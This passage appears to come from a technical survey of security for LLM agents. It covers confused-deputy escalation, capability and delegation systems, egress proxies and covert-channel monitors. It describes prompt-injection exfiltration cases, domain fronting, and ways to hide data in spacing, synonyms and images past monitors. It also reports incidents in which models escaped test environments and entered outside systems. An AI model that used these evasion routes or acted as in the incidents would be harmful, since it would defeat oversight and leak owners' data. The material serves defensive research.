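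Monitors at the edge of the machine also handle second names for a file well, because the operating system has already resolved the name by the time it opens the file. They need changes to handle files that run later. KAIROS can hold a suspicious file until its effect appears, but it must decide by the end of the task, and a developer's editor may not run the file until the next day. Its policy also still refers to paths and destinations. As a partial safeguard, Hempel and colleagues require any file the agent writes to inherit the labels of everything the agent has read, so copying secret data to a new name does not remove its restrictions.

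Policies on tool calls need to change the most. The proofs about Cedar and Progent policies are still correct, but they cover only the names in a request. For a policy to hold for the objects behind those names, software has to resolve each name to an object before the policy engine evaluates the request, and the tool must then act on that object without looking the name up again. A broker can do this for files but usually can't for email addresses, since the accountant's address might forward to other people without the sender's knowledge.

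Information-flow labels stay attached to data after the agent reads it, but they can fail when first assigned. If the owner labels the bank file by its path, the agent may read the same file under another name and receive it without a label. The label therefore has to be attached to the object rather than to its name.

People and models that judge requests need to know which object a name resolves to, and their approval should lapse when that object changes. Standing permissions are furthest from meeting these requirements. In Claude Code and Codex CLI, they match the text of a command, so, as Hossen points out, they remain in force even when the files behind the command change.

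## Can an agent gain authority it was not given?

When a harmless-looking name leads the invoice assistant to the payroll file, the operating system still checks whether the assistant may open it. The check succeeds because the assistant runs as the owner, who may read that file. The assistant has then used authority that its task did not require. Privilege escalation means obtaining or using authority that the policy did not grant. An agent can do this by using its own rights for someone who lacks them, by taking credentials left where it can read them, or by combining its rights with those of another program.

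### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that any Tymshare customer could run. The customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to change the file, even though the customer did not.

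Hardy found no check on the file name that would have solved the problem. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had legitimate access to the compiler's own directory. A rule protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was originally correct and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

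The compiler had both the customer's authority and its own, and no way to specify which one a particular write should use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Authority over things other than files also needed separate mechanisms.

Li and colleagues classify prompt injection as the same problem, because the invoice assistant uses the owner's authority even when the instruction came from the attacker's invoice.

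### Credentials within reach

A password or API key usually works for whoever presents it. An agent that finds one can do anything it permits, including actions the agent's own policy forbids. Li and colleagues found that coding agents can often reach such credentials.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a slimmer OpenClaw with added defences. In agents of this type, skills and plugins receive the agent's full privileges as soon as they load, and all outgoing calls share one set of credentials. The researchers planted marked credentials in the agents' workspaces, ran 406 attack tasks and searched nine output channels for the marks. The attacks included malicious extensions, memory tampering and prompt injection.

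Across the three platforms and five models, between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on platforms without hardening, because a plugin runs as ordinary code inside the agent's main process and its success doesn't depend on how the model responds. SeClaw reduced the overall attack success rate for GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features such as the loader for plugins that come with skills. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was about 22% on every platform, hardened or not.

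### Rights combined through other agents

By default, dividing work among several agents doesn't reduce what each one can do, though it could. Li and colleagues tested sub-agents in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with three permission modes for each. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

An agent may also give a message more weight because of who appears to have sent it. Codex CLI passes a sub-agent's report to the parent under a plain-text label, and a sub-agent can write an identical label inside its report. Claude Code and Gemini CLI reformat the report so that a forged label can't pass as a real one. But when Li and colleagues inserted a forged record into a saved session, all three products loaded it as a message from the user. Anyone who can edit a saved session can therefore write instructions in the user's name.

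*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a confused deputy problem involving two agents. A user installs a third-party search agent in a system where agents broadcast messages to one another. The search agent has hidden instructions to request that the front door be unlocked before each search. It has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent does and carries out the request. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result if a web page injects the request.

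Two agents can also combine rights that are harmless separately. If one agent is allowed to read the bank file and another is allowed to write to suppliers, the first can send the balances to the second, which can then pass them on to suppliers.

### Names that carry their own authority

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, so the attack would fail without any check on file names. The compiler could still record its statistics.

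Hardy's later operating system, KeyKOS, used capabilities throughout. Hardy reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

An invoice is only text, so it can contain the payroll file's name but not a capability for it. If the assistant could open files only through capabilities, the attacker could not make it open the payroll file. But the task requires the assistant to hold a capability for the bank file. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer decided in advance which capability each write would use, whereas a language model chooses while it works, and injected text can change its choice. Capabilities therefore protect resources an agent has not been granted, but a misled agent can still misuse the ones it has.

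### Capabilities that a compiler can track

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues address part of that gap with a system called TACIT. The agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. Files, network connections and other resources are available only through capabilities, and the compiler records in each value's type which capabilities the value might use:

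T^{c₁, …, cₙ}

This describes a value of type T that may use capabilities c₁ to cₙ. If the set of capabilities is empty, the value is pure. A pure function can calculate a result but cannot write a file or send a message.

The agent's code requests a capability for a particular folder and uses it within a block of code. If the block returns a function that would read another file later, the compiler rejects the program, because the function's type would have to include the folder's capability, which does not exist outside the block.

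TACIT also puts secret data in a wrapper. The agent's code can apply only pure functions to the contents, and the result stays wrapped. A trusted local model can summarise wrapped data, but the agent's own model receives only a placeholder. If the owner wrapped the bank file, a planted instruction could still make the assistant write code that emails the balances, but that code would not compile. The legitimate summary for the accountant would also stay wrapped until someone authorised its release.

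Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets, sometimes posing as an administrator.

| Model | Attack | Trials without a leak, secrets wrapped (%) | Trials without a leak, secrets unwrapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injection | 100 | 100 |
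| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user | 100 | 81.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injection | 100 | 97.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user | 100 | 27.3 |

Both models resisted nearly all the injections even without the wrapper, so it made the most difference when the user was malicious. Wrapping the secrets did not reduce task completion, which was 99.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 90.0% for MiniMax M2.5. On AgentDojo's standard tasks, TACIT blocked every injection except one.

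Writing typed programs did little harm to task performance in these tests. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, a larger program contains a gap where an action should go, and the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks the code as if a programmer had typed it there, so the agent can use only the tools and capabilities the program makes available at that point. If any part fails the check, none of the code runs.

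LACUNA lost more performance, solving 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap would matter to most users, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two methods as on par. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% of the tasks and ordinary tool calls solved 33.2%.

The compiler's guarantee doesn't cover outside programs that the agent's code starts. For those, TACIT relies on a list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. The guarantee also excludes covert channels such as timing, and it depends on a lot of code being correct, namely the compiler, the capability library and the runtime.

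### Rules about who is behind a request

Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every program, and a program cannot waive it for its own files or tools. Ji and colleagues apply this to agents in a system called SEAgent.

They define privilege escalation more broadly than usual. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil the user's request q. An action τ is an escalation if

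τ ∉ T_q

By this definition, an agent escalates its privileges whenever it does something unnecessary, even if its permissions allow it. In practice, nobody has a list of T_q, so SEAgent looks for suspicious paths instead.

Developers first give each tool five attributes:

- what it acts on (local, external or physical);
- what it does (read, write or execute);
- how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high);
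- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered;
- whether its output is general or personal.

Agents and databases get simpler labels. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow wherever a message or result passes from one to another. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its rules. Each rule specifies a path, a condition on the attributes along it, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

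One SEAgent rule denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, no matter how many agents are in between. In the front-door attack, the path runs from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool. SEAgent blocks the call even though the lock agent is trusted and using its own tool. An ordinary capability system would allow it, because the lock agent has the right to open the door.

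SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on legitimate work with API-Bank, a separate benchmark of tool use. SEAgent wrongly flagged 5.13% of tasks that used three or more tools and none that used one or two. The evidence on confused deputies is more limited because it consists of worked examples, such as the front door case. A larger test with several agents ran without the policy, so it measured task completion and overhead but not protection.

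SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, instead of denying it by default. Its path rules can also block legitimate requests. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, a homeowner asks an agent to let their daughter in, using the ID in a recent message, but an attacker's message supplies a different ID. CaMeL follows the correct plan but uses the attacker's ID, so it admits the wrong person. SEAgent could prevent this by treating messages as unfiltered outside content, but the same rule would refuse the homeowner's request even when the ID was genuine. Similarly, SEAgent's rule against emailing sensitive personal data would block the invoice summary if the owner had labelled the bank file as sensitive personal data.

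### Delegation that can only narrow

An agent that hands part of its task to another should pass on only the authority that part requires. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) enforces this with signed capability tokens. A gateway in front of the tools accepts a call only with a valid token, which specifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. In its banking policy, a token for sending money covers one payment and lasts 30 seconds.

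An agent may derive a new token for a sub-agent only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

The primed symbols belong to the sub-agent's token. Its action a and resource r must stay the same, its number of calls b and expiry time e cannot increase, and its number of further handovers d must fall. So every chain ends, and no agent in it can have a broader permission than the first agent. When the last agent makes a call, the gateway checks each token back to the original.

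These conditions compare a token only with the one it came from, so an agent allowed one payment could give two sub-agents one payment each unless the gateway also counts calls across the whole chain.

Narrow tokens don't prevent misuse of a permitted action, so AgentCap also checks the source of important arguments. If a payee's name appears only in an untrusted document, it issues no token for the payment. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions:

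| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AgentCap (%) | Attack success with AgentCap (%) | Fall in tasks completed without attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63 | 5.09 | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23 | 0.00 | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24 | 8.63 | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95 | 0.00 | 5.9 |

Neither benchmark is designed to test delegation, so most of the benefit here must come from the checks on individual calls. The evidence on delegation comes from scripted scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand a token's authority or reuse the token in an unrelated session. The researchers wrote the policies for the benchmarks by hand, based on their tools and tasks, and some of the attacks that still succeeded used arguments or fields that those policies left unprotected.

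Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, sets an upper limit when a task begins. If T is what the task's template permits, P what the principal may do and S what the agent service may do, the agent gets at most

T ∩ P ∩ S

The agent's authority may shrink during the task, but widening it requires a new grant. Limiting the compiler to rights that both it and the customer held would have protected Tymshare's billing file, because the customer had no right to it. The same limit would have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, since the customer had no right to that file either. Intersecting rights therefore can't replace capabilities when a program acting for a user needs some authority of its own.

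Silverlock also describes gaps in existing standards for delegation. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access to online services, can record earlier actors in a chain, but it doesn't define limits for each task. A related standard, DPoP, requires the sender to prove possession of a secret key with every request, so a stolen token is useless by itself. But the proof covers the request's method and address, not its body or a tool's arguments, so it would remain valid if someone changed the recipient of a payment. Silverlock therefore recommends finalizing the complete request before approval and running exactly that request.

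### Credentials behind a proxy

Designers can prevent an agent from obtaining a key by storing keys outside its sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that does this. Code in the sandbox sends a request without a key. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, identifies the destination and the sandbox, adds the right key and forwards the request. The agent never holds the key, so it can't print it, save it in memory or give it to another agent.

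Cloudflare compares the proxy service it sells with two alternatives. An ordinary API token placed in the sandbox is simple but can leak. An identity token that the agent exchanges for a short-lived access token is safer, but many services don't accept identity tokens. The proxy works with services that accept only ordinary API tokens, and it can add restrictions those services lack, such as read-only access.

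A proxy stops theft of the credential but not its misuse. If the attacker's invoice leads the assistant to email the bank file, the proxy will attach the owner's mail credential to that request too, unless a rule about recipients or contents blocks it.

### Whether a right can ever leak

Before deploying a system, a designer might want to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could give an agent a particular right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, called this the safety problem. They extended the access matrix with commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a file's owner might share it with a friend:

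if own ∈ A[owner, file], then add read to A[friend, file]

No algorithm can solve the safety problem for every system of this type. The commands can imitate any computer program, using the matrix as memory. An algorithm that solved the problem for every system could therefore also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

The result holds only if the number of subjects and objects has no fixed limit. With a limit, the matrix would have finitely many possible states, and software could in principle check them all. Agents that create files, sub-agents and sessions as they work are closer to the unlimited case.

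However, the theorem does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but admitted that such systems are unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors in the original paper, one of them in a proof about these simple systems, but the main result stands. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the problem is still undecidable even if removing rights is forbidden.

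Other restrictions are more useful. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size, according to the computer-security textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from O'Reilly. Rights in their system move only along "take" and "grant" links, so deciding safety means searching a graph for a suitable path.

Another helpful restriction is that delegation can only narrow permissions. If every token is at least as limited as its parent, no handover creates a new permission, so a designer only has to examine the tokens that the policy can issue initially. AgentCap includes software that examines them. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it checked all 28 pairs and found none that let an agent hold both sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It also found that two conflicting rules prevented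 any agent from ever getting permission to delete a customer.

Even a correct proof of this kind may miss a confused deputy. The door opened even though the smart-lock agent never gave its right to the search agent. Harrison and colleagues could represent such indirect use with a command that gives a subject a right and immediately removes it. But the designer would first have to recognise where indirect use is possible, and any message to a language model might make it possible.

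### Passing on and taking back

Critics of capabilities object that they are hard to withdraw because whoever holds one can pass it on. An access list is a column of the access matrix and records everyone who may use one object, while a capability list is a row and records everything one subject may use. An owner with an access list can withdraw all access to the bank file by clearing its column, but an owner who has handed out capabilities may have to find every copy.

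Newer designs reduce this problem. TACIT's capabilities stop working when their block of code ends. AgentCap ties each token to one agent and session, so a copy is useless elsewhere. Its gateway also checks for revocation at every step of the chain. Short lifetimes limit the damage from an undetected copy.

Revocation cannot undo what an agent has already done. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each suspicious event. With the default settings, the agent loses write permission after the second event and all its permissions after the third. By then, its first call could already have sent out a bank file.

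Stopping the agent may not work either. When Li and colleagues used Claude Code's command for stopping a background task, the command reported success but the process kept running. A gateway that checked every call could still refuse that process's later requests, but an already open connection might bypass a new check. Silverlock's design therefore closes or reauthorises open connections when an agent is about to receive protected data, and withholds the data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new limits.

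## Can a single exit for data be guarded?

An assistant that is allowed to read the bank file and send email can leak the file without gaining any new authority. Egress control deals with the point where data leaves the agent's environment. Designers remove every route out except one, which leads to a proxy, a program that makes network connections for other programs. Software can then check all outgoing data in one place.

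### How a request gets out

Anthropic describes this arrangement in its guidance on secure deployment. The agent runs in a container (an isolated environment that shares the host machine's kernel) with no network connection. The container's only link to the outside is a socket, a local channel to a proxy on the host.

Suppose the invoice assistant runs this way, and the owner permits only a web-based mail service. When a script tries to email the summary to the accountant, the request goes through these steps:

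1. The script gives the proxy the name of the mail server. It can't connect to the server directly, or even look up the server's address, because the container has no network.
2. The proxy compares the name with its allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the request or asks the owner.
3. The proxy looks up the name and connects to the address it gets.
4. If the proxy can decrypt the request, it checks the contents, such as the type of request and the account it uses.
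5. It adds the owner's mail credential, which the script never holds.
6. It forwards the request and records it in a log.

Anthropic uses the same kind of proxy for Claude Code's sandbox, where it can also apply custom rules to outgoing traffic.

Programs usually learn the proxy's address from settings they can ignore. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents*, an outside examination of the agents that Anthropic hosts for customers, found the same proxy address in ten settings, so that as many programs as possible would use it. A program that ignores the settings still can't send data out if no other route exists, which is how the design meets Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

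### Names, addresses and encryption

A simpler control is a firewall rule that lists the IP addresses an agent may contact. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) explains why this fails for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Online services are identified by name, and the addresses behind a name can change, so a rule based on last week's addresses may block the real service today. It may also let the agent contact an unrelated site, because hosting companies reuse addresses and often serve many sites from a single address.

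The rule therefore has to refer to the name, and software has to track which addresses the name points to. According to Podala Narasimha, Microsoft's and Google's managed versions of Kubernetes supported such rules in late 2026, though Google's accepted at most 50 addresses per name. Amazon's version did not support them, so its customers needed extra software or a proxy.

Which program looks up a name also matters, because the lookup is itself a message that can reach an outside server. Podala Narasimha's example policy lets the agent look up any name. If only the proxy performs lookups, it can check each name first.

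Encryption limits what the proxy can check. Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the destination, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt it has to rely on the site name the program supplied. Claude Code's default proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to use domain fronting, in which it names a permitted site but asks for a different one inside the encrypted connection. Docker, which makes container software, gives the same warning about its sandboxes for agents.

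To inspect the request, the proxy has to take the destination's place in the encrypted connection. It presents its own certificate in the destination's name, decrypts and checks the request, and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. Programs in the sandbox accept this only if they have been configured to trust the proxy's certificates, and programs that accept only the genuine certificate stop working. The proxy also decrypts every password and document sent through it, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Pluto Security found that every request from Anthropic's hosted agents is inspected this way.

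Inspecting traffic allows finer rules. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a read-only mode for OpenAI's coding agent, in which the proxy lets through only the types of request meant for fetching information and blocks one type of connection whose encrypted contents it can't examine. This prevents the agent from posting a message or deleting a record, but the agent can still send out a secret by writing it into the web address of a page it requests.

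### Protection that doesn't depend on persuasion

A check on the destination gives the same result whether the agent is following its principal, a planted instruction or its own mistaken idea. This is useful in cases like a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, in which Claude Code sent cloud login keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's classifiers had nothing to detect because the user had supplied the harmful prompt. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have sent the keys too.

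A proxy with a short allowlist would have blocked the upload regardless of anyone's intentions. The prompt also instructed Claude to encode the keys before sending them. Encoding could defeat a filter that searches for keys in their usual form, but it doesn't affect a check on the destination.

Podala Narasimha supports egress control with an observation that Simon Willison popularised. Serious harm usually requires an agent to have three things at once: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something. Removing any one of them limits the damage. The invoice assistant needs both the invoices and the bank file to do its job, so the owner has to restrict its communication.

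*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a restriction helps. An agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B was asked to summarise web pages containing a hidden instruction to send out a secret from the agent's context. The agent sent out all or part of the secret in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, it sent nothing to the attacker's server.

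They then tested defences one at a time, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data (%) | Runs in which data got out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Marks around untrusted text | 100 | 100 |
| Both of these | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Allowlist of domains | 100 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3 | 0 |
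| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist gives the clearest result, because the agent tried to send data in every run and none of it got out. But Lan and colleagues used an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the list, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who can receive data at a permitted domain.

The results for the last two filters are harder to interpret. Both act after the model has written its request, yet the model made far fewer attempts when they were on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text under monitoring, but they don't explain how it would have known about the filters.

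In some of the 480 runs, the agent was instructed to split the secret into four pieces and send each one separately. The first request contained sensitive data in 26.3% of these runs, compared with 96.7% when the agent sent everything at once. A filter that examines one request at a time could miss such pieces, but an allowlist blocks each of them. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, with some data reaching the attacker in about 77% of these runs, compared with 99% of the others. The exact leak rates may be unreliable, because the published rate for the first three requests is lower than the rate for the first alone, which is impossible under Lan and colleagues' definition.

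### An allowlist for each agent

Agents with different jobs need access to different outside services. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) presents a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leak could expose patient records. Development agents may contact a model provider, the code-hosting service GitHub and a project tracker. Operations agents may contact the model provider and two messaging services, Slack and Telegram. The network blocks and logs everything else. Maiti notes that, in practice, the rules need updating as services change addresses, and developers sometimes need temporary access to a new destination.

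Maiti's history of the fleet shows that the company was still moving to this architecture, although the abstract describes it as deployed. The agents started in February 2026 with unrestricted outgoing traffic. In March the company added logging and a filter on name lookups, which alone doesn't stop a program that already has a numerical address. The allowlist for each agent was part of the next version. The case shows how an operator might divide up destinations, but Maiti doesn't measure leakage under any version, so we can't tell from it how well the division works.

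### A permitted address and the wrong recipient

An allowlist controls which server receives the data, but one server can hold data for many people. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that may contact Anthropic's servers, because the product can't work otherwise. The report showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the uploads because Anthropic's address was on the allowlist.

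Anthropic concluded that an entry on an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits everything a program can do at that address. Let D be the set of permitted destinations and R(d) the set of people who could receive data sent to destination d. The allowlist then lets data reach anyone in

⋃_{d ∈ D} R(d)

For Anthropic's own address, this set included every customer with an account. For GitHub it includes the public, since anyone can read a public repository. Docker warns that agents could leak data through broad domains of this kind.

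Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic and passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token. A request with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the check.

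The fix is possible because each virtual machine has only one legitimate account. The invoice assistant's mail service also has one account, but it can send email to many recipients, and an attacker needs no key to receive it. Like other monitors at the edge of the machine, the proxy can't easily tell from a web request who the recipient is.

Podala Narasimha points out that the model's provider is almost impossible to remove as a destination for data, because the agent has to send its context there. The only protection at this exit is to put less into the context.

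A log may not reveal these leaks. Anthropic notes that once hostile text has steered an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Information hidden in permitted messages

Suppose the proxy checks recipients correctly and the owner permits letters to suppliers. The attacker, who is a supplier, receives what looks like an ordinary letter about a mismatched invoice, but the assistant has encoded the firm's bank balance in the number of spaces between the words. This is a covert channel, and both attacks that got past Zero-Trust Agent Cells used one.

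*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tests a monitor for covert channels. Metere's company includes the monitor in its software for running agents. Researchers have developed ways of hiding data in text that no statistical test can detect, so the monitor mostly changes messages instead of trying to recognise hidden data. It removes invisible characters, standardises spacing and word choice, and can delay messages. It also estimates how much hidden data each message could carry and limits the total for each destination.

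Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in a message and others that try to recover them after the monitor has acted. If X is a hidden bit and Y is the bit the receiver recovers, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The sum covers all four combinations of hidden and recovered bits. If the receiver recovers every bit, the result is 1 bit for each bit hidden. If the recovered bits are unrelated to the hidden ones, p(x,y) = p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the capacity is zero. Metere applies a standard correction for small samples. A simpler estimate based on the receiver's accuracy would rarely be exactly zero, because a receiver that only guesses is seldom right exactly half the time.

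For text and timing, Metere reports these results from 20 trials per channel:

| Where the bits are hidden | Capacity removed, default settings (%) | Capacity removed, everything enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, text-direction marks and look-alike letters | 100 | 100 |
| Order of fields in structured data | 100 | 100 |
| Number of spaces or repeated punctuation marks | 0 | 100 |
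| Choice between synonyms | 0 | 100 |
| Blocks of encoded data | 0 | 100 |
| Time between messages | not applied | 100 |

With default settings, the monitor flagged every trial of the text channels but let several through unchanged. One of them, a block of encoded data, can carry up to 6 bits per character, enough to send the whole bank file quickly. The owner would find out only from the log.

Full enforcement closes these channels but interferes with ordinary messages. The monitor rewrites word choices and may hold back legitimate attachments. It has to send messages at a fixed rate to close the timing channel, because rounding the sending times still left about a fifth of that channel's capacity. Even the default settings may damage some messages. Metere treats invisible characters as having no legitimate use in an agent's text, but ordinary Persian spelling uses one of them. The benchmark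 measures leakage but not how many normal messages the monitor damages.

Images and sound can hide far more data than text can. The monitor rounds each colour value in an image so that the two lowest bits no longer carry information. A receiver then recovered 50.6% of the bits hidden in the lowest position and 50.0% of those in the next, about what guessing would give. For sound, the monitor removes tones that are too high or too quiet for people to hear, after which the receiver recovered 52.7% and 51.1% of the hidden bits. The monitor also puts unsigned images in an order that the sender didn't choose. Without this step, the order of four images could carry log₂(4!) ≈ 4.6 bits.

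Several channels remain wholly or partly open:

- **Brightness.** The monitor can't make every image equally bright without ruining it, so it rounds average brightness to one of eight levels. Each image can still carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
- **Deeper colour bits.** Data in the third-lowest bit or above survives the default settings. Removing it would change images more visibly.
- **Audible sound.** The monitor defeated the encodings that Metere tried, but Metere calls this an arms race and makes no general claim.
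- **Message size.** Metere lists it as a channel but reports no result for it.
- **Parts outside the message text.** Interactive blocks and the data that accompanies a message need checks of their own.
- **Signed media.** The monitor leaves an image or recording unchanged if an approved program has signed it, so an attacker who controls that program can hide data freely until it restarts.

At three bits per image, an agent could leak a bank balance of up to a million dollars, rounded to the dollar, in seven images, because the balance fits in 20 bits. A random 128-bit key would take 43 images. Even a perfect monitor would let one bit through, because an agent can always signal by sending a message or not sending it.

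The zeros in the table apply to the encodings that Metere wrote. The monitor uses a fixed set of rules to standardise synonyms, and Metere acknowledges that no such set covers every quirk of phrasing. An optional stage has a language model rephrase the whole message, which should remove more of these quirks. Metere did not include this stage in the benchmark, and a planted instruction might mislead that model too.

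### When the exit fails

A single exit concentrates the risk in one piece of software. Anthropic reports that standard components such as virtual machines held up across its products, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. It advises caution with custom components in general, because attackers have tested them far less.

In July 2026, OpenAI models being evaluated escaped a test environment through an internal service they were allowed to use, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, eleven days after the escape began. The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet while working with another company's test environment and entered real organisations' systems.

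OpenAI's test workloads had no direct internet access, but a service they could reach did. An allowlist therefore has to account for everything that each permitted service can contact in turn. If S is the set of services an agent can contact directly, the designer has to examine every system reachable from S in any number of steps. OpenAI announced the following changes to its research environments:

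- Workloads may contact only a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and OpenAI is limiting indirect routes through shared services and cloud infrastructure.
- High-risk workloads get no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a cached service for particular tasks.
- Two separate layers isolate these workloads from the network, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own limits.
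- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the internal services that these workloads can still reach.
- Detectors check permitted connections for intrusions, signs of stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the failure of one workload or service should no longer be enough to open a route out. OpenAI is also building tools that use its models to attack these boundaries continuously. Two layers of defense help most if they don't share a weakness, as they might if both ran the same proxy software. Detectors for unusual data volumes could catch someone copying a database, but they probably wouldn't catch a balance hidden in seven images.

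OpenAI has not published test results for the changes it announced. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside analysis it commissioned from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, covered events between July 7 and July 13, before the new controls existed.

### Measuring what still leaks

If the proxy works correctly and no other route exists, a single exit guarantees that data leaves only for permitted destinations and that every request is logged. This stops most of the simple attacks, in which an agent sends a file to a stranger's server. It does not control who receives the data at a permitted destination or prevent a permitted message from carrying hidden data. A person may approve a particular release, as in declassification, but the proxy can verify only that the visible message matches the approval.

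How much these gaps matter depends on the amount of data that can pass through them. Let n_d be the number of messages an agent sends to destination d in a day, and c_d the average number of bits that an unauthorised party there could recover from each. The daily leak is then

L = Σ_{d ∈ D} n_d c_d

Each existing test measures only part of L, so these tests alone are not enough to judge an exit. Lan and colleagues recorded whether any data reached one forbidden server. Metere measured recoverable bits, but the scripts mostly used one hiding place at a time, and the measurements did not cover a whole day's traffic.

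A better test would give a capable agent a secret and full knowledge of the monitor, and let it combine channels over many messages. The test would cover every permitted service, name lookups and message sizes, using the operator's actual settings. People other than the monitor's designers should write the attacks. The agent should also do its normal work during the test, so that the results include delayed or spoiled messages and unfinished tasks.

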